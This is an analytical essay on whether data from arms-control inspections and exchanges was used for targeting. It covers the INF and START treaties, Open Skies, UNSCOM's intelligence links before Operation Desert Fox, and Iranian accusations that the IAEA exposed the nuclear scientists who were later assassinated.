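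In 1964 the United States publicly proposed that both sides freeze their numbers of bombers and missiles and allow extensive inspections. Moscow refused the inspections. American officials privately concluded that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own production facilities either, but that they couldn't be sure of Soviet compliance without inspections.

Satellites made a similar agreement possible eight years later. SALT I, the first result of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of missile launchers in 1972 without inspectors. Neither side could reliably count missiles by satellite, but both could count silos and submarines, so the negotiators limited those. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide its launchers from them. Soviet negotiators would not provide figures for their own forces, so the negotiators relied on American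 figures.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, this was a closed deal, and neither government gave the other a list of sites. But the deal did not make the silos safe. Satellites had already found them, and during the 1970s both sides built missiles accurate enough to destroy them.

### The scanner at the factory gate

Counting missiles from space worked less well once they could move. The Soviet SS-20, which threatened Western Europe, traveled on a launcher that could change position at night. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned it and all other land-based intermediate-range missiles, but satellites alone could not show that none remained.

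American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. As an agreement came closer, officials in Washington began to think about what Soviet inspectors would see in return, including stealth technology, advanced radar and manufacturing methods. The CIA recommended against on-site inspections. Others called the original demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast-cereal factory.

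A single Soviet missile plant nearly prevented the treaty. It made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had the same first stage, but their second stages differed in size. Inspectors could have told them apart by opening every canister that left the plant, but they would have learned the technical details of a legal missile. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could identify the banned missile while revealing little else. Soviet officials watched the scanner closely and later complained that it had collected images several centimeters larger than the rules allowed.

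Soviet leaders had also begun to doubt their own military's objections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, General Staff chief Sergei Akhromeyev warned that inspectors in Europe would discover how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The political leaders outvoted him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that resistance to inspections had mostly been an attempt to hide weaknesses. Some objections made on security grounds therefore served to spare the military embarrassment rather than to protect the country.

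Under the INF Treaty, the two sides also exchanged the locations of their missile bases. This posed limited risk because they had agreed to destroy the missiles within three years. An attacker who kept the list would have found many bases empty or closed, though the Soviet Union later used some for SS-25 missiles.

### What START revealed about silos and mobile missiles

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 was a harder test because it limited long-range weapons that both countries intended to keep. The information they exchanged could therefore stay useful to an attacker for decades.

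Each side declared how many missiles, launchers and bombers it had and where it based them. A companion agreement covered the most sensitive details, which were the coordinates of silos and other facilities and the diagrams of inspected sites. Either government could publish the initial figures from the treaty's main data exchange, but neither could publish the other's coordinates or diagrams without its consent. The two governments therefore shared these details with each other while keeping them from other countries and armed groups.

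Rivals gained little from disclosed silo locations. Building a silo takes many months of digging and concrete work, and each superpower had already found the other's silos by watching their construction from space. The exact coordinates may still have corrected small errors on a target map.

Mobile missiles were harder because START had to let inspectors count them without helping an enemy find them in a war. The treaty fixed where the launchers were based but left their movements much freer. Up to ten road-mobile launchers could share a home base, called a restricted area, of no more than 5 square kilometers. The base was surrounded by a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, nearly the size of England. A few times a year, each side could ask the other to open the garage roofs at selected bases and display the launchers to the requesting side's satellites. In a crisis, a country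 could disperse all of its launchers and suspend inspections while they were away.

| | Missiles in silos | Missiles on road-mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| What START disclosed | The coordinates of the silos | Home bases and deployment areas |
| What satellites could already find | Nearly all the silos | Bases, and launchers in the open |
| What the rival still didn't know | Little about location | Where launchers were after they dispersed |
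| What protected them | Thick concrete, or launching before a strike arrived | Not being found |

The size of the deployment area made mobile launchers much harder to destroy once they left their home base. Suppose that one nuclear warhead destroys any mobile launcher within 5 kilometers. It could destroy all ten launchers while they were at their home base, but an attacker would need about 1,600 warheads to cover the whole deployment area, even if none of the blasts overlapped. That is more than a quarter of the 6,000 warheads that START allowed each side.

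This arrangement gave up some safety in peacetime to preserve it in a crisis. It depended on warning, since an owner who didn't see the attack coming would lose the launchers that were still at their bases.

New START, which took effect in 2011, continued the data exchanges and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Perkovich recounts in *No Losers* that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Each government is now less certain how many weapons the other has deployed, but both still have the coordinates they exchanged earlier, which remain correct for most of the silos.

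### The return of Open Skies

Eisenhower's idea became a treaty in 1992, when members of NATO and the former Soviet bloc signed the Treaty on Open Skies. After it took effect in 2002, members could fly unarmed observation planes over one another's entire territory at short notice. The host could send its own people on the flight, and the cameras could not show details smaller than about 30 centimeters. Any member could obtain copies of the photographs, which helped countries without satellites but also gave more governments access to the images.

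In May 2020 the United States announced that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and it left that November. The Trump administration accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia. It also said Russia appeared to be using images from treaty flights to help plan attacks on critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precise conventional weapons. In 1955 Moscow had accused Washington of wanting photographs for much the same purpose.

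Defenders of the treaty replied that the flights revealed little that Russia could not get elsewhere. Companies had been selling satellite images that showed details as small as about 30 centimeters since the mid-2010s, and Russia had its own spy satellites. This reply seems right for power stations, ports and other large sites that do not move. It is less complete for other targets, since a plane can fly below clouds that would block a satellite's camera. The administration did not publicly identify any target that Russia had found through an Open Skies flight. Russia left the treaty in 2021.

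### Did anyone use treaty data to plan an attack?

No publicly known attack relied on data from the INF Treaty, START, New START or the Open Skies Treaty, and no published war plan names these exchanges as the source of its targets. The United States made the most direct official accusation of such use in 2020, but gave no public evidence.

This is weaker reassurance than it may seem, because governments keep war plans secret for decades, and a planner who used START coordinates to correct a silo's position would leave no trace outside the government. Military planners are unlikely to have ignored accurate coordinates in their own government's files. More likely, the data made little difference because they already had satellite images of nearly everything on the lists.

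On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to attack Russian long-range bombers at several air bases. Some commentators wrongly claimed that New START had forced Russia to leave the bombers outside, where the drones could hit them. The treaty prohibited hiding weapons in ways that would prevent the other side from checking compliance, but it didn't require countries to park bombers in the open. Russia had also suspended its participation two years earlier. Information about the targets was available without the treaty, because the bases were well known and anyone could see the aircraft in commercial satellite images.

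Both superpowers also kept some of their nuclear missiles on submarines, and no treaty required them to say where those submarines were at sea. This protected them regardless of how carefully they handled the data, because an attacker who knew the position of every silo could still have expected retaliation.

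## Was inspection information used to attack Iraq?

Attackers probably used what inspectors learned in Iraq, though there is no known case of this under the Cold War treaties. In the 1990s UN inspectors searched Iraq for forbidden weapons, and the United States lent them staff and equipment. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed many of the places the inspectors had studied.

American officials admitted some of what journalists reported, witnesses or records support other parts, and the people involved disputed the rest. The claim that planners used the inspectors' findings to choose targets is mostly an inference, though a strong one.

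### An inspectorate with borrowed staff

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and any missile that could fly more than 150 kilometers. The Council also banned imports of Iraqi oil until Iraq complied. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, checked the nuclear program, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked the rest.

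Hans Blix, who then headed the IAEA, later told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), a British investigation of the 2003 war, that the inspectors could go anywhere, ask to see anyone and receive intelligence from governments. According to *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999), UNSCOM's leaders thought they might finish in a year. But until 1995 Iraq denied having had a biological weapons program, and the inspectors did not grasp until that year how elaborately it was hiding evidence from them.

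The IAEA had its own nuclear experts, but UNSCOM started with no staff, so governments lent it their own people and paid them. The Mail & Guardian noted that this left the inspectors open to the charge that their first loyalty was to their countries. Inspectors signed contracts promising never to pass data to their governments, but Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that UNSCOM's large teams traveled through Bahrain, where they were briefed at an American base before each mission and debriefed afterward. The IAEA did not use the base.

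UNSCOM's task also led it toward Iraq's most sensitive secrets, because the guards and security officers who hid the weapons programs were the ones who protected President Saddam Hussein. Anyone who learned how they hid documents would learn something about how they protected him.

### What the United States collected

In 1996 UNSCOM began listening to the radios of these security units. Lippman and Gellman (1999) report in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that inspectors at first carried commercial scanners, and that analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings. In 1998 a more advanced American system replaced the scanners. Weiner reports that only a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to it.

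American officials admitted much of this. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration confirmed installing the intercept equipment, which it said UNSCOM had requested. The United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepted information that concerned weapons and kept the rest. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that officials called the intelligence a byproduct of the inspectors' work and denied that its purpose was to undermine the Iraqi government.

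Accounts differ on who controlled the system. Scott Ritter, a former American marine who led UNSCOM's work against Iraqi concealment, said that UNSCOM ran the early operation and threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety. In Lynch (1999), *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, he said the United States then "bullied their way in and took it over", and had not once briefed UNSCOM on the results by the time he resigned in August 1998. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM, said the charge that he had handed over control was completely false. Neither man was a neutral witness, because Ritter had resigned in protest at American policy and Butler was defending his job.

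A more serious allegation appeared in March 1999, when the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had used them since 1996 to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that this operation reportedly had nothing to do with forbidden weapons, and that UNSCOM did not know about it. The operation is well reported, but the Post relied on unnamed officials and the United States has not admitted hiding the antennas. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

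There is better evidence that some inspectors also worked for intelligence services. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that this "certainly happened", though he didn't know how often. He had no reason to exaggerate the failings of a fellow UN body, but he had not investigated UNSCOM and was not relying on records. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

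### From inspection files to a target list

Iraq stopped cooperating with most inspections in August 1998 and with monitoring in October. It backed down in November, hours before a planned attack, and the inspectors returned. The IAEA then reported that Iraq was cooperating enough for it to do its work, but UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still withholding documents and blocking some searches.

The bombing campaign, Operation Desert Fox, began on 16 December and lasted 70 hours. The White House (1999) wrote that the decision to attack followed Butler's report of 14 December. Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq* says that Washington and London gave the order on 13 December because they expected the report to be negative.

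Officials said the aim was to damage Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs and its ability to threaten its neighbors, but the list of targets suggests a wider aim. *Desert Fox Delivery* (Arkin, 1999) gives the figures, which come from the American military.

| Official category | Targets | Hit | What it included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defenses | 34 | 24 | Sites that threatened attacking aircraft |
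| Command and control | 20 | 18 | Palaces, party and intelligence headquarters, state broadcasting |
| WMD security | 18 | 18 | Headquarters and barracks of Saddam's guards |
| WMD industry and production | 12 | 12 | Mostly missile research and production |
| Republican Guard | 9 | 9 | Bases of an elite army force |
| Airfields | 6 | 5 | Bases for drones and helicopters |
| Economic | 1 | 1 | Part of an oil-smuggling route |

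Arkin, a defense analyst, counted 49 of the 100 targets as parts of the regime. In 1991 American aircraft had hit only two installations connected with Saddam's protection, but in 1998 such places made up a fifth of the list. The "WMD security" label let planners count a bodyguard barracks as a weapons target. The label was partly justified, because the guards had hidden weapons programs.

Arkin also made the most direct claim about inspection data. He wrote that UNSCOM had prepared folders on buildings it wanted to inspect, and that these became the basis of the folders pilots and missile crews used to attack those buildings. He cited the target list and conversations with almost a dozen unnamed officers and analysts. No American official has publicly confirmed the claim.

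Other reporting only partly supports the claim that inspection information was used to attack Iraq. Lynch wrote that it was unclear whether the intercepts had helped choose targets, but noted that the bombs hit several organizations UNSCOM had been watching, as well as the home of the man in charge of concealment. Vest and Madsen (1999) complained that press accounts of the spying differed on almost everything, including which agencies were involved. The Washington Institute credited seven years of intelligence with allowing more precise targeting, but that intelligence could include satellite pictures and defectors' stories as well as UNSCOM's work.

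Even so, American planners very likely made some use of what UNSCOM had learned. The American commander, General Anthony Zinni, wanted to bomb only sites that analysts had identified with high confidence. UNSCOM had cameras at all the suspected missile facilities and had cataloged machines that Iraq could not easily replace. This information may have determined which buildings met Zinni's standard. How much it added is much less certain, because the United States already knew about some targets in 1991, including one of Saddam's residences.

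The inspectors' departure also helped Iraq. The CIA's *Iraq* (1999), a joint intelligence report declassified in March 2026, concluded that Iraq probably started moving equipment as soon as the inspectors began to leave, about 18 hours before the bombing. The strikes damaged 16 weapons-related sites, but analysts expected Iraq's main missile program to recover within a year. The report does not explain how planners chose the sites, though censors removed many passages. The attack also led Iraq to keep inspectors out for almost four years, so the United States lost its best source of information.

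### Why did Iraq obstruct the inspectors?

Iraq secretly destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and had suspended its programs by 1996, although Saddam hoped to revive them after sanctions ended. He could have avoided a lot of pain by letting inspectors confirm the destruction and the suspension.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein resisted inspections because he feared for his safety. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the inspections it wanted would have revealed how he was protected. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that hid the weapons programs was also in charge of his personal security. Almost all the inspections that Iraq blocked involved places like these. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger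 the regime.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, any inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States were too dangerous for Iraq. The recordings are strong evidence because the speakers did not expect outsiders to hear them. But much of the argument relies on a single earlier study of Iraqi records, and evidence also supports other explanations.

One explanation is that Saddam was bluffing. He had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988 and may have wanted it to think he still had chemical weapons. *Beware of Dog* draws on his FBI interrogations to argue that he hoped to deter Iran and other enemies. Coe and Vaynman think that investigators gave this motive too much weight. A prisoner might well prefer to describe himself to his captors as a clever strategist rather than a frightened man. Bluffing also does little to explain why the obstruction was concentrated at palaces and security offices.

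Another explanation is that Iraq's leaders saw little benefit in cooperating. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that they expected sanctions to continue whether they revealed more or kept denying everything. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found that Iraq's leaders associated the inspectors' presence with continued sanctions.

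Saddam may not have chosen some of the obstruction. Braut-Hegghammer also emphasizes that Saddam had trouble controlling his subordinates. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

Iraq could have had all these motives at once. Fear for the regime seems to best explain why Iraq blocked searches of palaces and security offices, while the hopelessness of getting sanctions lifted better explains why it was so slow to volunteer information. The difference between the two inspectorates in December 1998 fits the first explanation, since the IAEA had stayed away from the American base and had less need to investigate Saddam's guards. The IAEA had also nearly finished its work, which gave Iraq fewer reasons to resist it.

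### How fear came to look like guilt

American officials generally took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) reports that analysts came to assume the regime always deceived inspectors because it had weapons to hide. That assumption was understandable, since Iraq had lied for years about its biological program.

An inspector who overlooks a state's fear of attack can be far too confident that a blocked search means hidden weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is hiding weapons, and that a guilty state would block a given search 90% of the time. If an innocent state would block it only 10% of the time, a blocked search raises the chance of guilt to 90%. But if an innocent state would block it 60% of the time because it fears an attack, the chance of guilt rises only to 60%.

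This error would have been hard to correct by looking at which searches Iraq blocked, because a guilty Iraq would also have protected the palaces and the guards' offices. The CIA reported in 1999 that the security service or individual officials probably kept the missile program's essential documents, so searching those places made sense. But each search also gave an innocent regime more reason to resist.

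Saddam may have misread the Americans as well. According to The Foreign Service Journal, he believed the United States must already know the true state of his weapons programs. If he did, its demands to search his palaces would have looked to him like an excuse to find him.

Iraq could not easily prove its innocence with paperwork either. Inspectors took the weapons Iraq said it had owned, subtracted those it said it had used against Iran or destroyed, and asked about the remainder. Iraq had destroyed many weapons without inviting witnesses, and its records were less complete than Blix had assumed, so the subtraction left a remainder even where no weapons existed. Blix recalled in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that he had warned governments not to treat "not accounted for" as "existing".

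Inspections were much easier in South Africa. After giving up its nuclear weapons, it handed documents to the IAEA and offered to take inspectors to any site they liked, including military ones. It had little reason to fear that the inspectors' governments would bomb those sites.

### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), and Blix became its head. Its staff worked under UN contracts and came from 44 countries, about three times as many countries as UNSCOM's staff. Only 10% were American. Teams traveled through Cyprus instead of the American base in Bahrain. UNMOVIC could also buy commercial satellite images, which made it somewhat less dependent on governments.

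Blix described his rules for intelligence in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* in June 2000. Governments could give UNMOVIC information but would get nothing in exchange. One specialist would receive all of it. Blix could also see it, and the government that supplied it would decide who else could. Blix promised to dismiss anyone he caught working for another agency. He also said looking for Saddam or for Iraq's anti-aircraft guns was not the inspectors' job.

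These rules could not keep everything from an attacker. Blix admitted that UNMOVIC might have to tell intelligence services what it was interested in, and they could learn something from its questions alone. UNMOVIC also reported to the Security Council, where the United States and Britain had permanent seats.

The rules could also make inspections harder. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, supported independent inspectors but thought a ban on sharing information with governments would be a mistake. For example, inspectors who found a suspicious machine might need to ask for details from the country that had sold it.

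Inspections resumed in November 2002. In January Blix reported that Iraq had let UNMOVIC into every site it wanted to inspect, and had nearly always done so promptly. The new rules may have helped, but the threat of invasion was probably more important. Coe and Vaynman believe that war could have been avoided if inspections had never endangered the regime. That is plausible for the 1990s, when Iraq could still have built up a record of openness. By 2003 Washington had spent years treating Iraqi resistance as proof of hidden weapons, and a few months of access did not change that view. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

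## Did IAEA information help kill Iran's nuclear scientists?

Assassins killed six scientists connected with Iran's nuclear program before 2025, most of them between 2010 and 2012. Almost 20 more died in the twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025. Iranian officials have often blamed the IAEA, which has inspected Iranian nuclear sites for decades. Its inspectors apply safeguards, the declarations and checks meant to show that a state isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Through this work, they meet scientists and engineers and learn what some of them do.

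There is no good public evidence that IAEA information led attackers to any of these people. Iran's best-documented complaint is about a report that came out after most of the early attacks, and attackers could have learned many of the names elsewhere. But a secret leak would be hard to disprove, and Iran gives the fear of one as a reason for keeping inspectors out.

### From spies to published names

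On 29 November 2010 a bomb killed the nuclear scientist Majid Shahriari in Tehran, and a separate attack wounded his colleague Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani. A few days later Iran's intelligence minister, Heidar Moslehi, said that "there are spies from intelligence services" among the IAEA's inspectors. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that he did not name any or elaborate. He blamed the attacks on Israeli, British and American intelligence, but in his published remarks he did not claim that inspectors had supplied the victims' names.

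In the second half of 2011, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told a conference in Tehran that Iranian investigations had shown that the IAEA "has provided the names of Iranian nuclear scientists to the Zionists", according to Radio Zamaneh's *Ahmadinejad accuses IAEA of releasing list of Iranian scientists*. He said this was how Israel had managed to kill them, but the quoted remarks contain no evidence.

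Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, made a more specific complaint in a letter on 18 November 2011 to Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general. Earlier that month the agency had reported signs that Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. Soltanieh wrote that releasing scientists' names "has made them targets for assassination by terrorist groups" and by Israeli and American intelligence, and that disclosing names broke the agency's own rules. *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011) found that the agency had named only one scientist as part of the suspected program, though it had also referred to unnamed researchers at three universities. The IAEA declined to comment.

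The named scientist was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom the agency considered a central figure in the suspected weapons work.

Iran also wrote a formal reply to the report, 64 paragraphs long and dated the same day as Soltanieh's letter. The IAEA later published the reply in *Communication du 8 décembre 2011 reçue de la mission permanente* (2012). Iran accused Amano of breaching confidentiality, but its examples were the number of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and the amount of nuclear material. It did not complain about the naming of scientists. Perhaps Iranian diplomats did not want to draw more attention to the names in a document meant for publication. Still, the reply suggests that the names were not Iran's main legal grievance.

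### The killing of Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan

On 11 January 2012 a motorcyclist attached a magnetic bomb to a car in Tehran's morning traffic. The explosion killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a 32-year-old manager at the Natanz enrichment plant, and his driver. Over the next nine days Iranian officials gave several different accounts of the IAEA's role.

The foreign ministry's spokesman, Ramin Mehmanparast, made the strongest accusation. He said that people who had come to Iran as inspectors had "identified Iranian scientists and given their names to the terrorist groups", according to a state media report quoted in emptywheel's *Once Again, Iran Protests IAEA Leaks* (2014). In remarks published two days later in ISNA's *Iran blames countries disclose names of scientists* (2012), he blamed whoever had disclosed the names but did not mention the IAEA. Taipei Times (2012) reported that the ministry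 wrote in an official letter that the CIA had "planned, guided and supported" the attack. The United States denied any role, and Israel's president said that, as far as he knew, his country had none.

On 17 January, Soltanieh wrote to the chairman of the IAEA's Board of Governors, condemning the killing and asking member states to take concrete steps against attacks on scientists. In the letter, which the agency published in *Comunicación de fecha 9 de febrero de 2012* (2012), he did not accuse the agency of leaking anything.

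Two days later Eshagh Al Habib, Iran's deputy ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that Ahmadi Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors. He said there was strong suspicion that the killers had used information from UN bodies. RFE/RL quoted him as giving two examples, "the sanctions list of the Security Council and interviews carried out by IAEA".

The agency's spokeswoman, Gill Tudor, replied the next day in an e-mail quoted in Otago Daily Times' *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing* (2012): "The Agency has not released this man's name. We do not know him." Ahmadi Roshan was not on the UN sanctions list either, so Al Habib's suspicion about the list was wrong in this case.

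The other half is harder to check. A manager at Natanz could easily have met visiting inspectors without anyone at the agency's headquarters knowing his name. Tudor could say what the IAEA had released, but probably couldn't know what every inspector might have told a government in private. Al Habib's evidence of a leak was a meeting, which shows only that a leak was possible.

### Later accusations

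Iranian accusations later extended to the killing of Fakhrizadeh, whom attackers ambushed near Tehran in November 2020.

In June 2025, shortly before the war, Iran said it had seized a large collection of secret Israeli documents. Iranian media reported that some showed that the IAEA had given scientists' names to Israel. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor as head of the agency, said he had received no official communication about the seizure. He added that the material seemed to refer to Soreq, an Israeli research center that the IAEA inspects, according to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*. His quoted remarks did not address the charge about names. A dated message from the agency naming scientists would be much stronger evidence than anything Iran offered in 2011 or 2012, if outsiders could confirm it was genuine.

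Mohammad Eslami, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, had an obvious opportunity to present such a message when he wrote to Grossi four times between 13 and 22 June 2025, while Israel, and finally the United States, was attacking. IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) contains the letters. In the first, Eslami mentions the attacks on scientists and accuses the agency of "negligence and inaction", which he thought could count as "a kind of consent". In the third, he accuses Grossi of "illegal participation in these aggressions". He does not accuse the agency of passing on names or mention the seized documents in any of the letters.

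Eslami came closest to complaining about targeting information in the first letter, where he objected to Grossi's public remark about one site that "very, very destructive force is needed to affect it". Eslami wrote that Israel was misusing such statements. A comment about how well a site is protected does bear on how an attacker could harm it, but this one was very general, and Israeli and American planners surely had their own estimates.

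Eslami returned to the subject in November 2026, telling the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had in effect become one of Iran's enemies and was "relaying information on to them". In the remarks quoted in Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026), he did not say what the information was or mention scientists. The IAEA did not immediately respond.

Much of this record comes from Iranian state media. They are good evidence of what officials said, but not of whether it was true.

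### What the dates rule out

The November 2011 report is the easiest part of the charge to test, because its date and contents are known.

| Date of attack | Target | Could the November 2011 report have exposed the target? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | Masoud Ali Mohammadi, killed | No. The report came 22 months later. |
| November 2010 | Majid Shahriari, killed; Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, wounded | No. The report came a year later. |
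| July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad, killed | No. The report came more than three months later. |
| January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, killed | The report came first, but the IAEA said it had never released his name. |
| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, killed | It did name him, but the UN had already done so in 2007. |

The report therefore cannot explain any of the attacks from January 2010 to July 2011. But Soltanieh's letter can be read as a warning about future attacks rather than an explanation of past ones. The dates also don't rule out an earlier, secret leak, which is what Ahmadinejad alleged.

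In Iran's formal reply, its diplomats argued that the agency had copied its allegations from American, Israeli and other Western intelligence services. If so, those services didn't need the report to learn the names they had supplied, which further weakens the complaint. The report could still have helped someone else, such as an armed group without its own sources. The intelligence services could also have learned from it which of their suspicions the agency took seriously.

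Fakhrizadeh's case is the only one in which the IAEA published information about the scientist before he was killed. But the Security Council had already put him on its sanctions list in March 2007, more than four years before the IAEA's report. His entry noted that the IAEA had asked to interview him and that Iran had refused, which shows in a small way how an inspector's request can itself become public information about a person. The entry didn't reveal where he lived, and Israel very probably knew of him anyway.

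### Where else attackers could have found names

The same Security Council resolution listed Abbasi-Davani as a senior defense ministry scientist linked to the Institute of Applied Physics. Attackers with no access to the IAEA could have read that entry three years before the 2010 attack on him. Abbasi-Davani's case therefore supports Al Habib's complaint about the sanctions list better than the case Al Habib was discussing. However, the Security Council is separate from the IAEA, and it published the name deliberately, to restrict Abbasi-Davani's travel and finances.

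Many of the scientists were also public figures. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* describes the careers of people Israel killed in 2025, including Abbasi-Davani. He had written more than 40 scientific articles, run Iran's atomic energy organization, served in parliament and stood for president. He had also recently said on television that Iran could make nuclear weapons and that he would work on them if asked. Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, a physicist who died in the same building, had published at least 98 articles and headed a national university system. The IAEA's November 2011 report (IAEA 2011) mentions Abbasi-Davani, but as the government official who had written to the agency.

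The report had described studies of how neutrons travel through materials, which can be useful for a bomb. In its formal reply, Iran called it ridiculous to think that anyone would publish top-secret weapons work, and said the researchers' openness proved they had nothing to hide. But if the researchers had published their papers, their names were public too. A reader could also have used the agency's description of an unnamed university researcher to search scientific journals for the name, so leaving out a name does not always hide a person.

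Israel obtained a much more revealing source in 2018, when its agents took Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. According to Iran International, the Israeli prime minister said they took 55,000 pages and another 55,000 digital files. Much of the archive concerns the Amad Plan, Iran's effort to build nuclear weapons, which officially ended in 2003 or 2004. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that the files include records of meetings in August and September 2003 at which Abbasi-Davani, Tehranchi, Shahriari and Ali Mohammadi discussed which work to hide. One picture shows Tehranchi at a test of equipment for filming explosions.

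An attacker could learn from records like these who had done what, which is much more useful than a list of names. But the records were 15 years old when Israel took them. Israel took them after the attacks of 2010 to 2012, so they cannot explain those attacks, but they are a plausible source for the killings of 2020 and 2025.

Finally, Israel recruited people inside Iran. During the 2025 war it offered rewards and safety to informants who would reveal secret nuclear work. Iranian leaders seem to accept that their security has failed. In November 2026 the speaker of parliament said the supreme leader had ordered an overhaul of the intelligence system after recent incidents exposed major gaps, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's supreme leader Khamenei orders intelligence overhaul*. An Iranian official embarrassed by such gaps has a motive to blame foreign inspectors.

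How much a leaked name matters depends on how many of these other sources an attacker has. In an invented example, a country employs 2,000 nuclear specialists, of whom 20 know how to build a weapon. An attacker choosing at random has a 1% chance of picking one of the 20. If public papers and old documents narrow the search to 60 people, including 15 of the 20, the chance rises to 25%. A leaked list of the 20 would then add five names and remove 45 false leads. A leak would add the most to what an attacker already knew or could easily find out if it named someone like Ahmadi Roshan, who was young and apparently on no public list. It would add almost nothing if it named Abbasi-Davani.

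### A name is not an address

An attacker who has a name still has to find the person, and the methods used in these killings show that the attackers knew much more than their targets' names. In January 2010 they set off a bomb on a parked motorcycle as Ali Mohammadi walked past. Rezaeinejad's killers shot him outside his daughter's kindergarten. *Covert bombing kills another Iranian nuclear scientist* (Yurman, 2012) reports that the attack on Ahmadi Roshan's car happened at 8:20 in the morning, during the commute.

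For each attack, someone probably had to learn where the victim lived or worked, what he looked like, and when he would be in a particular place. None of the published IAEA material described here includes such details, and neither does a sanctions entry with a job title. The most likely source is local agents who follow people, though phone and traffic data could also help.

An inspector could supply part of this information. An inspector who interviewed a scientist at a nuclear plant would know his face, his workplace and perhaps his working hours, but would be less likely to know which kindergarten his daughter attended.

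Names matter most at the start, when an attacker is deciding whom to follow, but even that step can go wrong. Iranian authorities at first called Rezaeinejad a nuclear scientist, but Radio Zamaneh reported that he turned out to be an electronics student with no part in the nuclear program. An unconfirmed Israeli account said he worked on a nuclear detonator and visited a nuclear laboratory every day. If he had no part in the program, the killers chose the wrong man, which would be a little surprising if they had an accurate list from inside the IAEA.

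### Publication, leaks and spies

Iranian officials have used words such as "release", "leak" and "spying" for things that happen in different ways and need different evidence.

*Publication* means that the agency itself includes a name in a report, which anyone can check. Soltanieh's letter was mainly about publication, although Ynet's *Iran* describes him as complaining of "security leaks". The distinction between publication and leaks was already unclear in November 2011. According to The Jewish Chronicle, Western media obtained much of the report before its release. The agency lifted the restrictions on the report on 18 November, the date of Soltanieh's letter.

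Confidential information about Iran's program certainly does leak. Financial Tribune's *IAEA Denies Leaking Iran's Confidential Info* recounts that in 2016 the Associated Press published part of a document about plans to expand enrichment after the first ten years of the 2015 nuclear deal. The AP said Iran had given the document to the IAEA, which rejected any suggestion that it was responsible for the leak (IAEA (2016)). Someone outside the agency could have leaked it, since the agency sends its reports to member governments and journalists often cite unnamed diplomats in Vienna. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*, an Iranian ambassador said that his country's objections to leaks went back more than two decades.

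These episodes give Iran good reason to doubt that what it tells the agency will stay secret, but they don't show that a scientist's name or address leaked. The known cases concern enrichment plans, quantities of material and the contents of reports, which are useful for judging Iran's progress but not for tracking a scientist.

Moslehi and Mehmanparast alleged *spying*, in which an inspector secretly works for a government. The allegation is not far-fetched, given Blix's account of UNSCOM, though the IAEA depended less on staff borrowed from governments than UNSCOM did. A competent spy would leave no public trace, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring here than it is for publication.

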